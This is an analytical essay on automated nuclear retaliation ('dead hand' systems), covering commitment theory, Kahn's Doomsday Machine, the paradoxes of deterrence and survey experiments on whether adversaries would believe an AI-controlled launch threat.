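Advanced AI could make leaders easier to kill and weapons easier to find, regardless of how long missiles take to arrive. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, could take away a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They discuss a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent systems will use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them.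 They also point out that only the president can order a launch, so if a drone killed the president, the United States might struggle to retaliate until it was clear who was in charge.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that a government with this fear might give launch authority to more people. More countries might also build dead hands, perhaps ones that would launch unless someone sent a cryptographic signal at regular intervals to stop them. They call such measures extraordinarily dangerous but think a desperate state might resort to them.

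They are unsure that AI could do what Aschenbrenner expects. Nuclear weapons are old technology and not connected to networks, so an attacker cannot hack them directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed. Submarines are hard to find partly because seawater limits how far engine noise and other usable information can travel, and greater intelligence does not change that physical limit. Countries would also respond to the threat by hardening their forces.

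There is already some evidence that drones can threaten nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones and destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers, a type that can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Ukraine did this without superintelligence, but the bombers were parked where satellites could photograph them. The attack therefore shows the risk to aircraft in the open and provides little evidence about the risk to submarines.

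Even if these fears are justified, they only partly support a dead hand. If AI could find and destroy the submarines along with the rest of the arsenal, a dead hand would have nothing left to launch. If AI only made presidents easier to kill, a dead hand could help, but so could giving more people the authority to launch. Drones able to reach a well-guarded president might also reach the sensors and transmitters a dead hand needs.

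## Commitment, calculated irrationality and threats that leave something to chance

An attack that killed a country's leaders would leave nobody able to order retaliation. But even if the leaders survived and could still reach their forces, an attacker might count on them to see no point in retaliating. Kroon (2022), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes retaliation as great harm inflicted for no useful purpose, since it comes only after deterrence has failed. An attacker who expects the victim to see this may not believe the threat. Strategists call this the credibility problem, where credibility means how likely the target of a threat thinks the threatener is to carry it out. A machine that retaliated without consulting anyone would seem to solve this problem, which gives automated retaliation a justification that does not depend on missile speed.

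### A game with two moves

Suppose an attacker decides whether to attack, and the defender then decides whether to retaliate. The numbers are illustrative, and each side prefers a higher number.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +10 | −100 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −100 | −101 |

The defender loses 100 points in the attack itself and one more if it retaliates. The extra point stands for harms such as fallout that drifts home or the guilt of killing people who had no say in the attack.

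Game theorists solve such a game by starting from the last move. After an attack, a defender who cares only about these numbers prefers −100 to −101 and does not retaliate. The attacker foresees this and attacks, because +10 is better than 0. The defender ends up with −100 even though its working weapons could have reduced the attacker's payoff by 110 points.

Now suppose a machine retaliates after any attack and the defender cannot stop it. The attacker would get −100 by attacking and 0 by not attacking, so it does not attack. The defender ends up with 0, which is 100 points better than when it could choose not to retaliate. It also avoids the harm it would suffer by retaliating, because there is no attack.

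The result depends on the attacker knowing about the machine and on the machine working as intended. It also depends on the attacker being sure that a human defender would hold back, since an attacker who only suspected this might be deterred even without the machine. Finally, the defender must be unable to switch the machine off after the attack, because otherwise it would face the same choice between −100 and −101 as before.

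### Schelling on commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling developed this reasoning in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). A commitment is a step taken in advance that makes it hard or impossible to back down from a threat. Schelling argued that one side in a conflict can gain by giving up options, because its opponent then has the last chance to avoid disaster. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this knows that the army will have to fight.

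Most commitments leave backing down possible but make its consequences worse. The American garrison in West Berlin was too small to stop a Soviet invasion, but Schelling thought that the deaths of its soldiers would make it very hard for a president to do nothing. In the two-move game, a two-point penalty for failing to retaliate would be enough, because the defender would then get −102 for doing nothing and −101 for retaliating. In ordinary disputes, a damaged reputation can be that penalty. But a government whose country is in ruins may not care much about its reputation, so a promise of nuclear retaliation is unusually hard to make credible this way.

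The game of chicken shows the effect of a complete commitment. Two drivers race toward each other, and the first to swerve loses. Suppose they each get 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −5 and the other gets +5. The best reply to a driver who will certainly go straight is therefore to swerve. In *On Escalation* (1965), Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist, imagined a driver who pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the opponent can see. Only the opponent can then prevent a crash. Kahn pointed out that this driver is in trouble if the opponent isn't looking or has also thrown out a steering wheel.

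Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, compare an automated launch system to the discarded wheel. A government can also make its threats more believable by delegating launch authority to officers, threatening in public or keeping missiles on high alert, but someone must still decide to fire. A computer will fire regardless of the consequences unless its programmers have told it to consider them. The paper quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

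Commitment is just as useful to an aggressor. Schwartz and Horowitz imagine that Russia has invaded Estonia and announces that a computer will launch a nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against the invading troops. Their survey experiments gave this idea some, but inconsistent, support. Horowitz and colleagues likewise expected that some states might automate, or threaten to automate, their launch procedures to coerce others.

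The comparison with chicken fits the Estonian case better than it fits retaliation for a nuclear attack. Two drivers without steering wheels are certain to crash, but two states with dead hands can live in peace indefinitely if neither attacks and neither system malfunctions. If each state ties its machine to a demand that the other is determined to refuse, however, they are in the drivers' position.

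### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Kahn called the idea behind the discarded wheel the "rationality of irrationality". A government can have good reason to commit itself to an act that it would have no good reason to carry out when the time came. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he took this to its limit with a thought experiment, the Doomsday Machine, which can destroy all human life and is buried deep enough to survive any attack. A computer connected to sensors across the United States sets it off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, and nobody can intervene.

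Kahn proposed that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable (the enemy cannot stop or evade it), persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine is as frightening and inexorable as anything could be, and its logic is easy for an enemy to grasp. Kahn was willing to suppose that it could be cheap and that its builders could make accidents very unlikely. He still rejected it because it was not controllable. If deterrence failed, the machine would automatically kill too many people.

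The two-move game does not capture this objection. A machine that destroys the attacker and one that destroys everyone both give a result of 0, because neither is used in the solution. The difference matters only if an attack comes anyway, perhaps because the attacker is reckless, misinformed or not a government. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but not yet announced it when a deranged American general orders an attack on his own authority. The machine could not deter a general who had never heard of it, and his attack would trigger it even though the American president is trying to stop the attack.

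Kahn meant the thought experiment partly as a challenge to strategists who wanted deterrence to depend on the certainty of mutual destruction, because he thought their plans had a milder form of the same fault. His challenge also applies to automated retaliation. A system like the one Lowther and McGiffin propose would launch existing weapons at targets a president had approved, so it would do far less harm than a Doomsday Machine. But a state would want the system because it is inexorable, and the state has to give up some control to make it so.

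### Seeming irrational

A leader can keep the choice of whether to retaliate and try to appear irrational enough to do it. Schelling observed that a reputation for being cool-headed and in full control is not always an advantage. If the attacker in the two-move game thinks the defender is furious or unstable, it can no longer assume that the defender will prefer a payoff of −100 to one of −101.

*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) recounts how Richard Nixon tried calculated irrationality during the Vietnam War. He told his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war, which he called his "Madman theory". In October 1969 the United States sent eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons toward Soviet airspace, where they turned and circled. Nixon also instructed Henry Kissinger to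 tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was out of control.

It didn't work. Nguyen Co Thach, a senior North Vietnamese diplomat, later said his government had seen that Nixon was withdrawing troops, so his "stick" was getting smaller. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, took the performance as a sign that Nixon was not a strong leader. Pauly and McDermott conclude that Nixon failed because his opponents saw him as calculating and trying to manipulate them.

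Convincing them might not have helped either. A target gives in to a threat to avoid punishment, but a madman may punish it anyway. Researchers have used this argument to explain why threats by erratic dictators often fail. A rule-based machine has an advantage over a leader who pretends to be mad, because its owner can announce what will set it off and what will not. The owner of a machine that has learned its criteria from data could not give such a clear assurance.

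### Leaving something to chance

Carrying out some threats would be so disastrous for both sides that nobody would believe a leader who made them. Schelling suggested that a state could instead create a risk of disaster that it does not fully control. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" and compared it to two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would fall. But one can step closer to the edge or dance on the loose gravel, and the other may give in before somebody slips. Schelling's purest real-life example was a fighter jet that "buzzes" another aircraft by flying dangerously close to it.

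Suppose country B holds an island that country A wants. B values the island at 10 points, and a nuclear war would leave B 100 points worse off than keeping the island in peace. A would not start such a war deliberately, but it can send warships and put its bombers on alert, which creates some chance of a war neither side intends. If that chance is 5 percent, B's expected loss from standing firm is 5 points (5 percent of 100), which is less than the island is worth. At 15 percent, the expected loss is 15 points, and B does better to give up the island. B yields when the chance of war multiplied by its loss from war exceeds the value it places on the island.

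A runs the same 15 percent risk as long as B holds out. If A would also lose 100 points in a war and values the island at 20, it can accept any risk up to 20 percent and should outlast B. If A values the island at only 5, it should back down once the risk passes 5 percent, well before B would. The contest therefore favors the side that cares more about the island, if both sides judge the stakes and the risk correctly.

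The political scientist Robert Powell formalized this idea in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). Let *w* be the value of winning the dispute, *s* the value of submitting and *d* the value of disaster. Standing firm at a risk *r* of disaster is worth (1 − *r*)*w* + *rd*, so a state should stand firm only while *r* is below (*w* − *s*)/(*w* − *d*). For B this limit is (10 − 0)/(10 + 90), or 10 percent. Powell treats this limit as a measure of a state's resolve. In his model the two states take turns, and each can give up, attack or raise the risk without knowing the other's resolve. A state can therefore overestimate a less determined rival and give in to it, and a crisis can end in a war that neither state chose.

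Powell had also identified a weakness in the theory, arguing in a 1985 article that if nuclear war always requires a leader's decision, and no sensible leader would make it, then nothing is left to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that the leader's own reaction is the uncertain part. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Neither event started a war by itself, because Kennedy and Khrushchev still had to decide how to respond. But neither leader could be sure what the other would do when frightened or humiliated.

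An automated system could start a war by mistake, without anyone deciding to, which would supply the element of chance that Powell could not find. A perfectly reliable system makes a certain threat, but a fallible one also leaves something to chance. That risk of accidental war gives the system's owner an advantage only if the target can end it by yielding. If A's machine has a 15 percent chance of starting a war whether or not B surrenders the island, B may as well keep it. A state that turned on such a system for a crisis would have to turn it off when the other side gave in. A state that left it running permanently would risk an accidental launch without gaining any bargaining power from that risk.

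### The paradoxes of deterrence

The credibility problem has a moral counterpart, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka described in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. It cannot bluff, because leaks or spies would probably expose the bluff. Yet it knows that retaliating would be wrong, because doing so would kill many millions of innocent civilians, set back the world's recovery, and perhaps add enough fallout to wipe out humanity.

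Kavka assumes that when a catastrophe and grave injustice are at stake, a person should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided this carries only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. The nation's intention to retaliate will very likely prevent the attack, so the risk of acting on it is small. Forming the intention is therefore right even though acting on it would be wrong. This contradicts the common belief that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong.

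Kavka's second paradox is that a rational and morally good person could not form this intention. Intending to do something involves being moved by one's reasons for doing it, and a good person would see conclusive reasons against retaliating. Vowing to retaliate would not be enough. Such a person could form the intention only by becoming a different kind of person, for instance through reeducation that made revenge seem more important than innocent lives. This leads to Kavka's third paradox, that good people might have a duty to corrupt themselves. Likewise, a nation already vengeful enough to retaliate might do wrong by becoming less vengeful.

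Kavka notes that a defender whose threats are not believed can give control of the punishment to a "retaliation-agent", which could be a person known to be vengeful or a machine programmed to respond automatically. The defender's own corrupted future self could also be the agent, and may be needed if the others are unavailable, but a defender with a suitable machine would not have to corrupt anyone.

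The philosopher David Gauthier tried to remove the conflict by arguing that if it is rational to make a threat, it is rational to carry it out. He defended this view in 1984 and restated it a decade later before withdrawing part of it. Suppose an attack is certain without a sincere threat but has a 5 percent chance with one. Without the threat, the defender gets −100. With it, the defender's expected payoff is 5 percent of −101, or about −5. On Gauthier's earlier view, a defender who made the threat for this reason should retaliate if the attack comes, because the plan allowed for that possibility from the start.

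Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, illustrates the general idea with Kavka's "toxin puzzle". A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money depends only on your intention, so by morning you seem to have no reason to drink the toxin. But if you know this at midnight, you cannot form the intention. Gauthier thinks the rational person drinks the toxin. He asks his critics to imagine being tied to a couch all night with a tube in the mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin at eight. They would agree that this was worth a million dollars, so he argues that it must be better still to resolve to drink the toxin and avoid the night on the couch. A dead hand serves the same purpose as the couch for a government that cannot rely on its own resolve.

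Gauthier then argues that threats differ from promises. A farmer who promises to help a neighbor in return for help with his own harvest is still better off after keeping the promise than if he had never made it. A farmer who threatens to let a shared lane fall into disrepair, and has to follow through when the threat fails, is worse off than if he had said nothing. Gauthier still allows threats that belong to a worthwhile policy. For example, a firm may rationally lose money punishing a competitor for cutting prices if it profits from the policy overall. But he excludes "apocalyptic" threats, where the loss from a failed threat would exceed anything the whole policy could have gained, and concludes that a rational person cannot sincerely make one. MacIntosh (2022) summarizes the change more starkly, saying that the 1984 theory supposedly covered both threats and assurances of cooperation,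 and the 1994 theory only assurances.

Gauthier's later test may not rule out nuclear retaliation. In the two-move game, the defender loses 100 points from the attack and one more by retaliating. If the threat kept the peace for forty years before it failed, and the enemy would otherwise have attacked at once, the country has still gained forty years of peace, even after it retaliates. Gauthier's exclusion fits better where the defender still has much to lose by retaliating.

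The best-known reply to Gauthier's original view is David Lewis's *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). Lewis saw no need to reconcile the threat with its execution, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong. In *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Dworkin agreed with Gauthier that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. Kroon describes the harsher conclusion that if rational people cannot bring themselves to retaliate, a deterrence policy that depends on their willingness is itself irrational. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if earlier commitments guaranteed retaliation. A working dead hand would provide that guarantee.

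### Moving the decision to the on switch

Lewis listed automatic retaliation among the ways to deter an attack without raising the paradox. Nobody has to act after the attack, so nobody has to intend to do something pointless or wrong. But as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, people still have to design the system, activate it and, if it has an override, choose not to use it.

Switching on the machine before an attack can prevent the attack, whereas a decision to retaliate afterward comes too late to prevent anything. In the two-move game, switching it on raises the defender's result from −100 to 0. A leader who would never order retaliation could therefore have a good reason to turn on a machine that would retaliate automatically. This is the strongest argument that automation solves the credibility problem, although the full 100-point gain assumes that the machine never fires by mistake.

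The attacker may still doubt that the system is turned on. In quiet times an attack is unlikely, so leaders have little reason to accept the risk of an accidental launch. In a crisis they have more reason, but they may be afraid to give up control just when a misread signal could be fatal. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system or announcing it publicly. They also note that a claim can have an effect even if the target only thinks it might be true.

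An off switch weakens the commitment if leaders survive an attack and can reach the switch, because they are then back to choosing between −100 and −101, and the attacker knows it. But a decapitation strike kills or isolates the people who could use the switch, so a dead hand with an off switch could still deter such a strike. It would add little against an attacker who spares the leaders and counts on their restraint.

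Automating retaliation also shifts the moral problem to the decision to turn the machine on. Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking a death, as a driver does by speeding to the hospital with a sick passenger, from risking that one will later kill deliberately, as a mild young man does by joining a violent gang. Corrupting oneself in order to retaliate is a risk of the second kind. Turning on a machine looks more like the first, since no person later chooses to kill. But the driver hopes to hit nobody whatever happens, whereas the machine's owner has arranged for millions of people to die under stated conditions. By Kavka's own assumption, turning it on could still be right if it were very likely to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to plan a massacre would still object.

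Another of Lewis's arguments counts against a dead hand. He thought the paradox had nothing to do with real nuclear deterrence, because no commander could ever know that retaliation was useless. After a large attack, the commander would know roughly where some of the bombs had fallen but not how much of the country would survive or what the enemy had left. A counterattack might destroy unfired weapons or help end the war, but it might also provoke an attack that would not otherwise have come. Lewis believed that an intention to strike back only if it was right, and only as much as was right, provided "deterrence galore", and that an intention to retaliate regardless was needlessly dangerous.

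A dead hand with a fixed rule retaliates whether or not retaliation would do any good. Its designers could try to satisfy Lewis by having it assess this first, but then an attacker could once again hope to escape retaliation. If the machine weighed the consequences as a sensible leader would, it might reach the same conclusion as the defender in the two-move game and not retaliate.

### Whether people would hold back

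All of this matters only if human leaders might not retaliate. In the game, they hold back because retaliating brings −101 instead of −100. If revenge is worth even two points to the defender, retaliating brings −99, which is better than −100, so the threat is credible without any machine.

Pauly and McDermott think revenge matters much more to nuclear deterrence than theories of rational choice recognize. Schelling wrote that inflicting suffering gains nothing directly, but Pauly and McDermott reply that people often enjoy hurting those who have hurt them, and that most people who commit violence believe it is justified. They also describe "psychic numbing", in which people become relatively less sensitive to suffering as the number of victims grows, so a leader might not be horrified enough by killing millions to stop.

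Some of their examples come from diplomacy. In 1991 Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the American people "would demand vengeance." During the 1973 Middle East war, Dobrynin told Kissinger that people in Moscow were so angry that they wanted to send troops. Both men were trying to influence an opponent, so their words are better evidence that diplomats expect others to believe in anger than that anger would have determined what either country did. The destruction of the battleship *Maine* in 1898 is stronger evidence that anger affects decisions. It enraged Congress, and President McKinley later said that peace might have been possible if public opinion had not been so inflamed.

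No leader has ever had to decide whether to retaliate for a nuclear attack, so the evidence is indirect. It also doesn't show that retaliation is certain. Pauly and McDermott stress that people differ greatly in how they react to the same provocation and how well they control themselves. A president might be overcome by grief or horror instead of rage. But this unpredictability is a problem for the attacker too, who would have to risk their own country's survival on the chance that the president would hold back.

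Honor and habits of obedience make restraint even less likely. Lewis argued that missile crews would have good reason to fire if ordered, because they would know less than the commander about what had happened, would share the commander's aims, and could hope to act together only by obeying. They have also sworn to obey. Lewis warned against inferring a government's intentions from its war plans, but he thought American plans, which included "massive attack options", would frighten an enemy anyway. Obedience makes retaliation more likely only if someone survives to give the order.

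Doubt about a leader's will is most reasonable when the attack is limited. Suppose a small strike does 20 points of damage to the defender, and retaliating would bring further strikes that raised the total to 100. A leader would retaliate only if revenge were worth more than 80 points, and one with most of the country intact might well hold back. A machine could make the threat certain, but if the attack came anyway, retaliation would raise the loss from 20 points to 100. After an attack that has destroyed nearly everything, leaders have little left to protect by holding back and good reason to be angry. A dead hand is meant for that kind of attack, where it would be useful mainly because the leaders might be dead rather than unwilling.

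## Whether an adversary would believe an automated threat

An automated retaliation system deters only an adversary who believes that it exists and is on. There is almost no historical evidence about whether adversaries would believe this, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain, which they report in *Delegating Destruction*. In their scenario, Russia has invaded a neighbor and threatens to use nuclear weapons first if NATO intervenes. The experiments did not ask about retaliation for a nuclear attack.

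### The Estonia experiments

The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to defend. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Schwartz and Horowitz kept the threat this small because respondents might not have believed a threat of massive attack, since such an attack would invite Russia's own destruction.

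In one version of the scenario, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, artificial intelligence launches a weapon automatically if Russia's warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake even if NATO did not cross it. They also said whether they would support crossing the line. The table compares the answers for the two versions.

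| Study | Sample and date | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Reaction to crossing the red line | Fear of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| 2 | About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Significantly higher | More opposition, but not significantly | Significantly higher |
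| 3 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | 39.1%, against 38.5% (not significant) | Support about 9 points lower | 28.2%, against 26.3% (not significant) |

In the first study, the automated version said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later studies because a real system might well have an override. The effect on belief remained, and they put it at over 13 points among more than 1,000 citizens in an August 2026 article, presumably referring to the second study. The effect on willingness to back down became too uncertain to be statistically significant. That fits the theory of commitment, since an override lets a leader back out of the threat, but the difference between the two samples could also be due to chance.

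*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier draft of the paper, also compares both threats with a vague warning that does not mention using nuclear weapons. In the first study, 35 percent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, and 56 percent thought so after an explicit threat of either kind. Members of Parliament gave an average estimate of 34.3 percent after the vague warning and 38.5 percent after the human-controlled threat. Automating the threat added only about half a percentage point, so most of the increase in the politicians' estimates came from Putin saying explicitly that he would order a nuclear attack.

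### Backing down without believing

The members of Parliament were less willing to cross the red line when the nuclear threat was automated, yet they did not think a nuclear attack was any more likely. This is odd because, in the theory of commitment, automation is supposed to deter by making the threat more believable.

The first of two explanations Schwartz and Horowitz offer is uncertainty. Politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody can bargain with, and so preferred the certain loss of giving in to the risk of nuclear war. But uncertainty about a probability doesn't by itself change the expected loss. Someone who thinks the chance of an attack is exactly 39 percent faces the same expected loss as someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 19 or 59 percent. The explanation works only if the politicians disliked the uncertainty itself,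 as many people do.

The other explanation is that an automated threat gives politicians a better excuse for backing down. A prime minister who abandons Estonia could tell voters that Russia had done something unprecedented. If this explanation is right, automation helps the state making the threat even when its opponents don't find the threat more credible. The surveys tested neither explanation.

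The result also rests on few people, since nine percentage points in a sample of 117 politicians is ten or eleven of them. Every politician in the sample read both versions, in random order, which makes small differences easier to detect but may have shown them what the researchers were comparing. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research finding that this rarely distorts answers much. They describe the effects across their studies as "meaningful but modest" and note that many respondents did not change their views at all.

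Fear of accidents might add to the pressure on the target. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that citizens who expect an automated system to fire by mistake may want to back down sooner. As with any threat that leaves something to chance, this works only if backing down ends the risk, so Russia would have to turn the system off once NATO gave in. But the survey asked about accidental use when NATO had *not* crossed the line.

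### From Estonia to a first strike

Schwartz and Horowitz told survey respondents that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. In the automated version, the agencies had also confirmed that the launch system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz did this to compare the two threats in a strong form, and they leave the effect of doubt to future research. The experiments therefore measure what an automated threat might achieve after a state has somehow proved that its system is real.

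The members of Parliament still doubted the threat after being told that Putin had given up control. If a working machine launches whenever it detects NATO missiles, and NATO fires missiles, the chance of a nuclear attack should be close to 100 percent, but they put it at 39 percent. They may have distrusted the intelligence, expected the machine to fail or assumed that Putin could override it. Schwartz and Horowitz think some respondents in the first study suspected a bluff.

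The experiments are also a poor guide to retaliation after a first strike. Russia's threat to destroy a British target over Estonia is hard to believe because carrying it out could bring nuclear retaliation on Russia. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is more believable to begin with, so automation would add less credibility to it. Even scholars who doubt that nuclear threats can win territory, such as Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, accept that such threats can deter an attack on the homeland.

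An attacker planning decapitation has another reason to doubt retaliation, since it hopes nobody will be left to order it. The Estonia scenario doesn't test this, because Putin is alive and in command throughout. Schwartz and Horowitz think some leaders without a secure second strike might see automation as a way to deter such an attack, and they call for research on threats outside a crisis. They also think automation could in theory make a threat to answer a conventional attack or a major cyberattack with nuclear weapons more believable. The surveys support this possibility better than the case for a dead hand, because they also tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first.

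An automated threat would have to convince a foreign leader who is considering a nuclear attack, whereas the respondents were deciding in the scenario whether to defend an ally. Most members of Parliament are not nuclear specialists, and the respondents faced no consequences for giving a reckless answer.

### Automation as a weapon for aggressors

Schwartz and Horowitz mainly conclude that a dead hand, which its defenders present as protection against a surprise attack, could also help an invader keep captured territory. A state could seize land quickly and then set up automated nuclear retaliation against anyone who tried to take it back.

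Nuclear weapons have not worked well for coercion so far. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the new situation. India fought back, and skeptics of nuclear coercion cite the war as an example of its failure. Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute such failures to the difficulty of making the threats believable, which automation might reduce.

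A weaker state could also use automation to limit a war it was losing. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government facing a stronger conventional opponent might announce that any attack on its homeland defenses would set off nuclear escalation. The opponent might then avoid targets it would otherwise have bombed. Even uncertainty about what would trigger a launch might make the opponent more cautious.

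Such threats can provoke a backlash. In the first British study, explicit nuclear threats, compared with the vague warning, made respondents see Russia as more dangerous, favor higher defense spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to strengthen these reactions, but found no significant difference between the automated and human-controlled threats. They note that any explicit threat already made opinion so hostile that it had little room to harden further. The timing also favors the aggressor, because new forces take years to build and the crisis may be over in days.

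Schwartz and Horowitz still advise NATO countries not to build an automated system, but they want governments to prepare for another state's automated threat. NATO could rehearse its response in war games, and governments could announce in advance that they would sanction any state caught building such a system. They also favor a binding ban on automated launch, though they admit that compliance may be impossible to verify. In *Out of the Loop* they suggest that threatened states could declare publicly that they will not give in, which would make it harder for their own leaders to back down. But if both sides commit themselves over the same territory, neither can easily back down.

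### Proving that the machine is on

A state can show that it has missiles, because foreign satellites photograph the silos and foreign radars track the test flights. Automated retaliation depends mainly on software, and Horowitz and colleagues point out that its effects are hard to demonstrate before a crisis or a war. They compare a state that automates its forces but cannot prove it to a driver in the game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window. The driver can no longer swerve, but the opponent does not know that. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it did not even try to convince its opponent that retaliation was automated.

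A demonstration would make the threat a little more believable. A government could invite foreign observers to watch a computer launch an unarmed missile without a human order. The observers would learn that the machine can launch, but not whether it will be on next month or whether the leader has a hidden switch to stop it. The enemy knows that a careful government would want such a switch, so that it could deter an attack and still stop a mistaken launch.

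Publishing the source code would be more informative, but Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to do it because an enemy might find a weakness in it. An attacker who knew exactly which signals triggered the launch could look for an attack that did not produce them. Even if a state published the code, nobody outside the government could be sure that the system was running it.

A government could also bluff. If other states believe in a machine that doesn't exist, the government gets the deterrence without risking an accidental launch. An adversary can therefore learn little from the announcement alone, because a government would want to make it whether or not the machine existed. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that leaders who make the claim publicly put their reputation at stake, and that a state caught lying will find it harder to convince anyone the next time. This argument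 is stronger for threats like the one over Estonia, where NATO could expose a bluff by sending aircraft. A false claim about retaliation for a nuclear attack could be exposed only by an intelligence leak or an actual nuclear attack.

Private warnings might also help convince the target, and so might its own spies, who could intercept orders or recruit someone who works on the system. But a state that relied on its enemy's spies would need them to discover the truth and be believed at home, and it would have to let them get close to its most sensitive military program.

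AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) observes that a rival's AI capabilities are much harder to estimate than its ships, tanks and nuclear weapons, which can be counted. It adds that arms races encourage exaggeration, citing the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead. This uncertainty makes it harder for an adversary to confirm a true claim about automated retaliation or dismiss a false one. Schwartz and Horowitz note that recent progress in AI has at least weakened the technical reasons for disbelief.

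### Whether leaders would give up control

The more serious reason for disbelief is political. A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, would never hand over the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorize a nuclear launch. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, since a government would be unlikely to publish requests for work on a secret launch system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that leaders in general want to keep their freedom to act so that they can control escalation.

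Some leaders have reasons to automate retaliation anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to be more believable from an autocrat who is known to distrust the military, or from a leader who is losing a war and willing to gamble. Horowitz and colleagues note that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Such a leader may feel more in control with a machine, because it replaces officers who might disobey.

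An adversary should also find it easier to believe in a dead hand that acts only after the leader has died than in the system from the experiments. In the Estonia scenario, Putin gives up a decision that he would otherwise make himself, during a crisis in which he might change his mind. A dead hand that waits for the leader's death takes no decision away from a living leader, although there is a risk that it acts too early. The system that Lowther and McGiffin propose is closer to the one in the Estonia scenario, because it would launch within minutes of a warning, while the president might still be alive.

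Adversaries may also doubt that the United States, which has a secure second strike, would accept the danger of automated retaliation. But the government would probably need money from Congress and a change to the policy in Section 1638 of the 2025 defense act. Both would leave a public record, which would help show that the system existed but not that it was switched on.

### How much belief is enough

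Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an adversary may consider backing down if it sees a reasonable chance that a state has really handed the decision to a machine, even if it isn't certain. A government might even be vague about this on purpose, much as the United States does not say exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan. This would give the adversary some doubt, and it would harm the government less if the claim turned out to be false.

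An adversary who partly believes an automated threat may respond with a threat of its own rather than with caution. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who is now deputy chair of the country's security council, alluded to the "Dead Hand" during an online quarrel with President Trump about the war in Ukraine. According to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025), Trump responded on August 1 by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines into position in case Medvedev's "foolish and inflammatory statements" were more than talk. Trump seems to have thought that Medvedev was probably blustering, but he still made a threat as a precaution, and he kept his deadline for Russia to accept a ceasefire or face sanctions.

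The episode is a weak test of whether an adversary would believe an automated threat, because Trump did not say which of Medvedev's remarks had prompted the order, or whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons (The Moscow Times, 2025). Medvedev is also known for extravagant threats, and he had not said what would trigger the system. The Kremlin soon played the matter down, and its spokesman said that American submarines "are always on alert in any case" (Shelton, 2025, *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*). Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, thought the strong American response helped deter Russian nuclear coercion, which suggests that a target can respond to a threat it only half believes by showing resolve.

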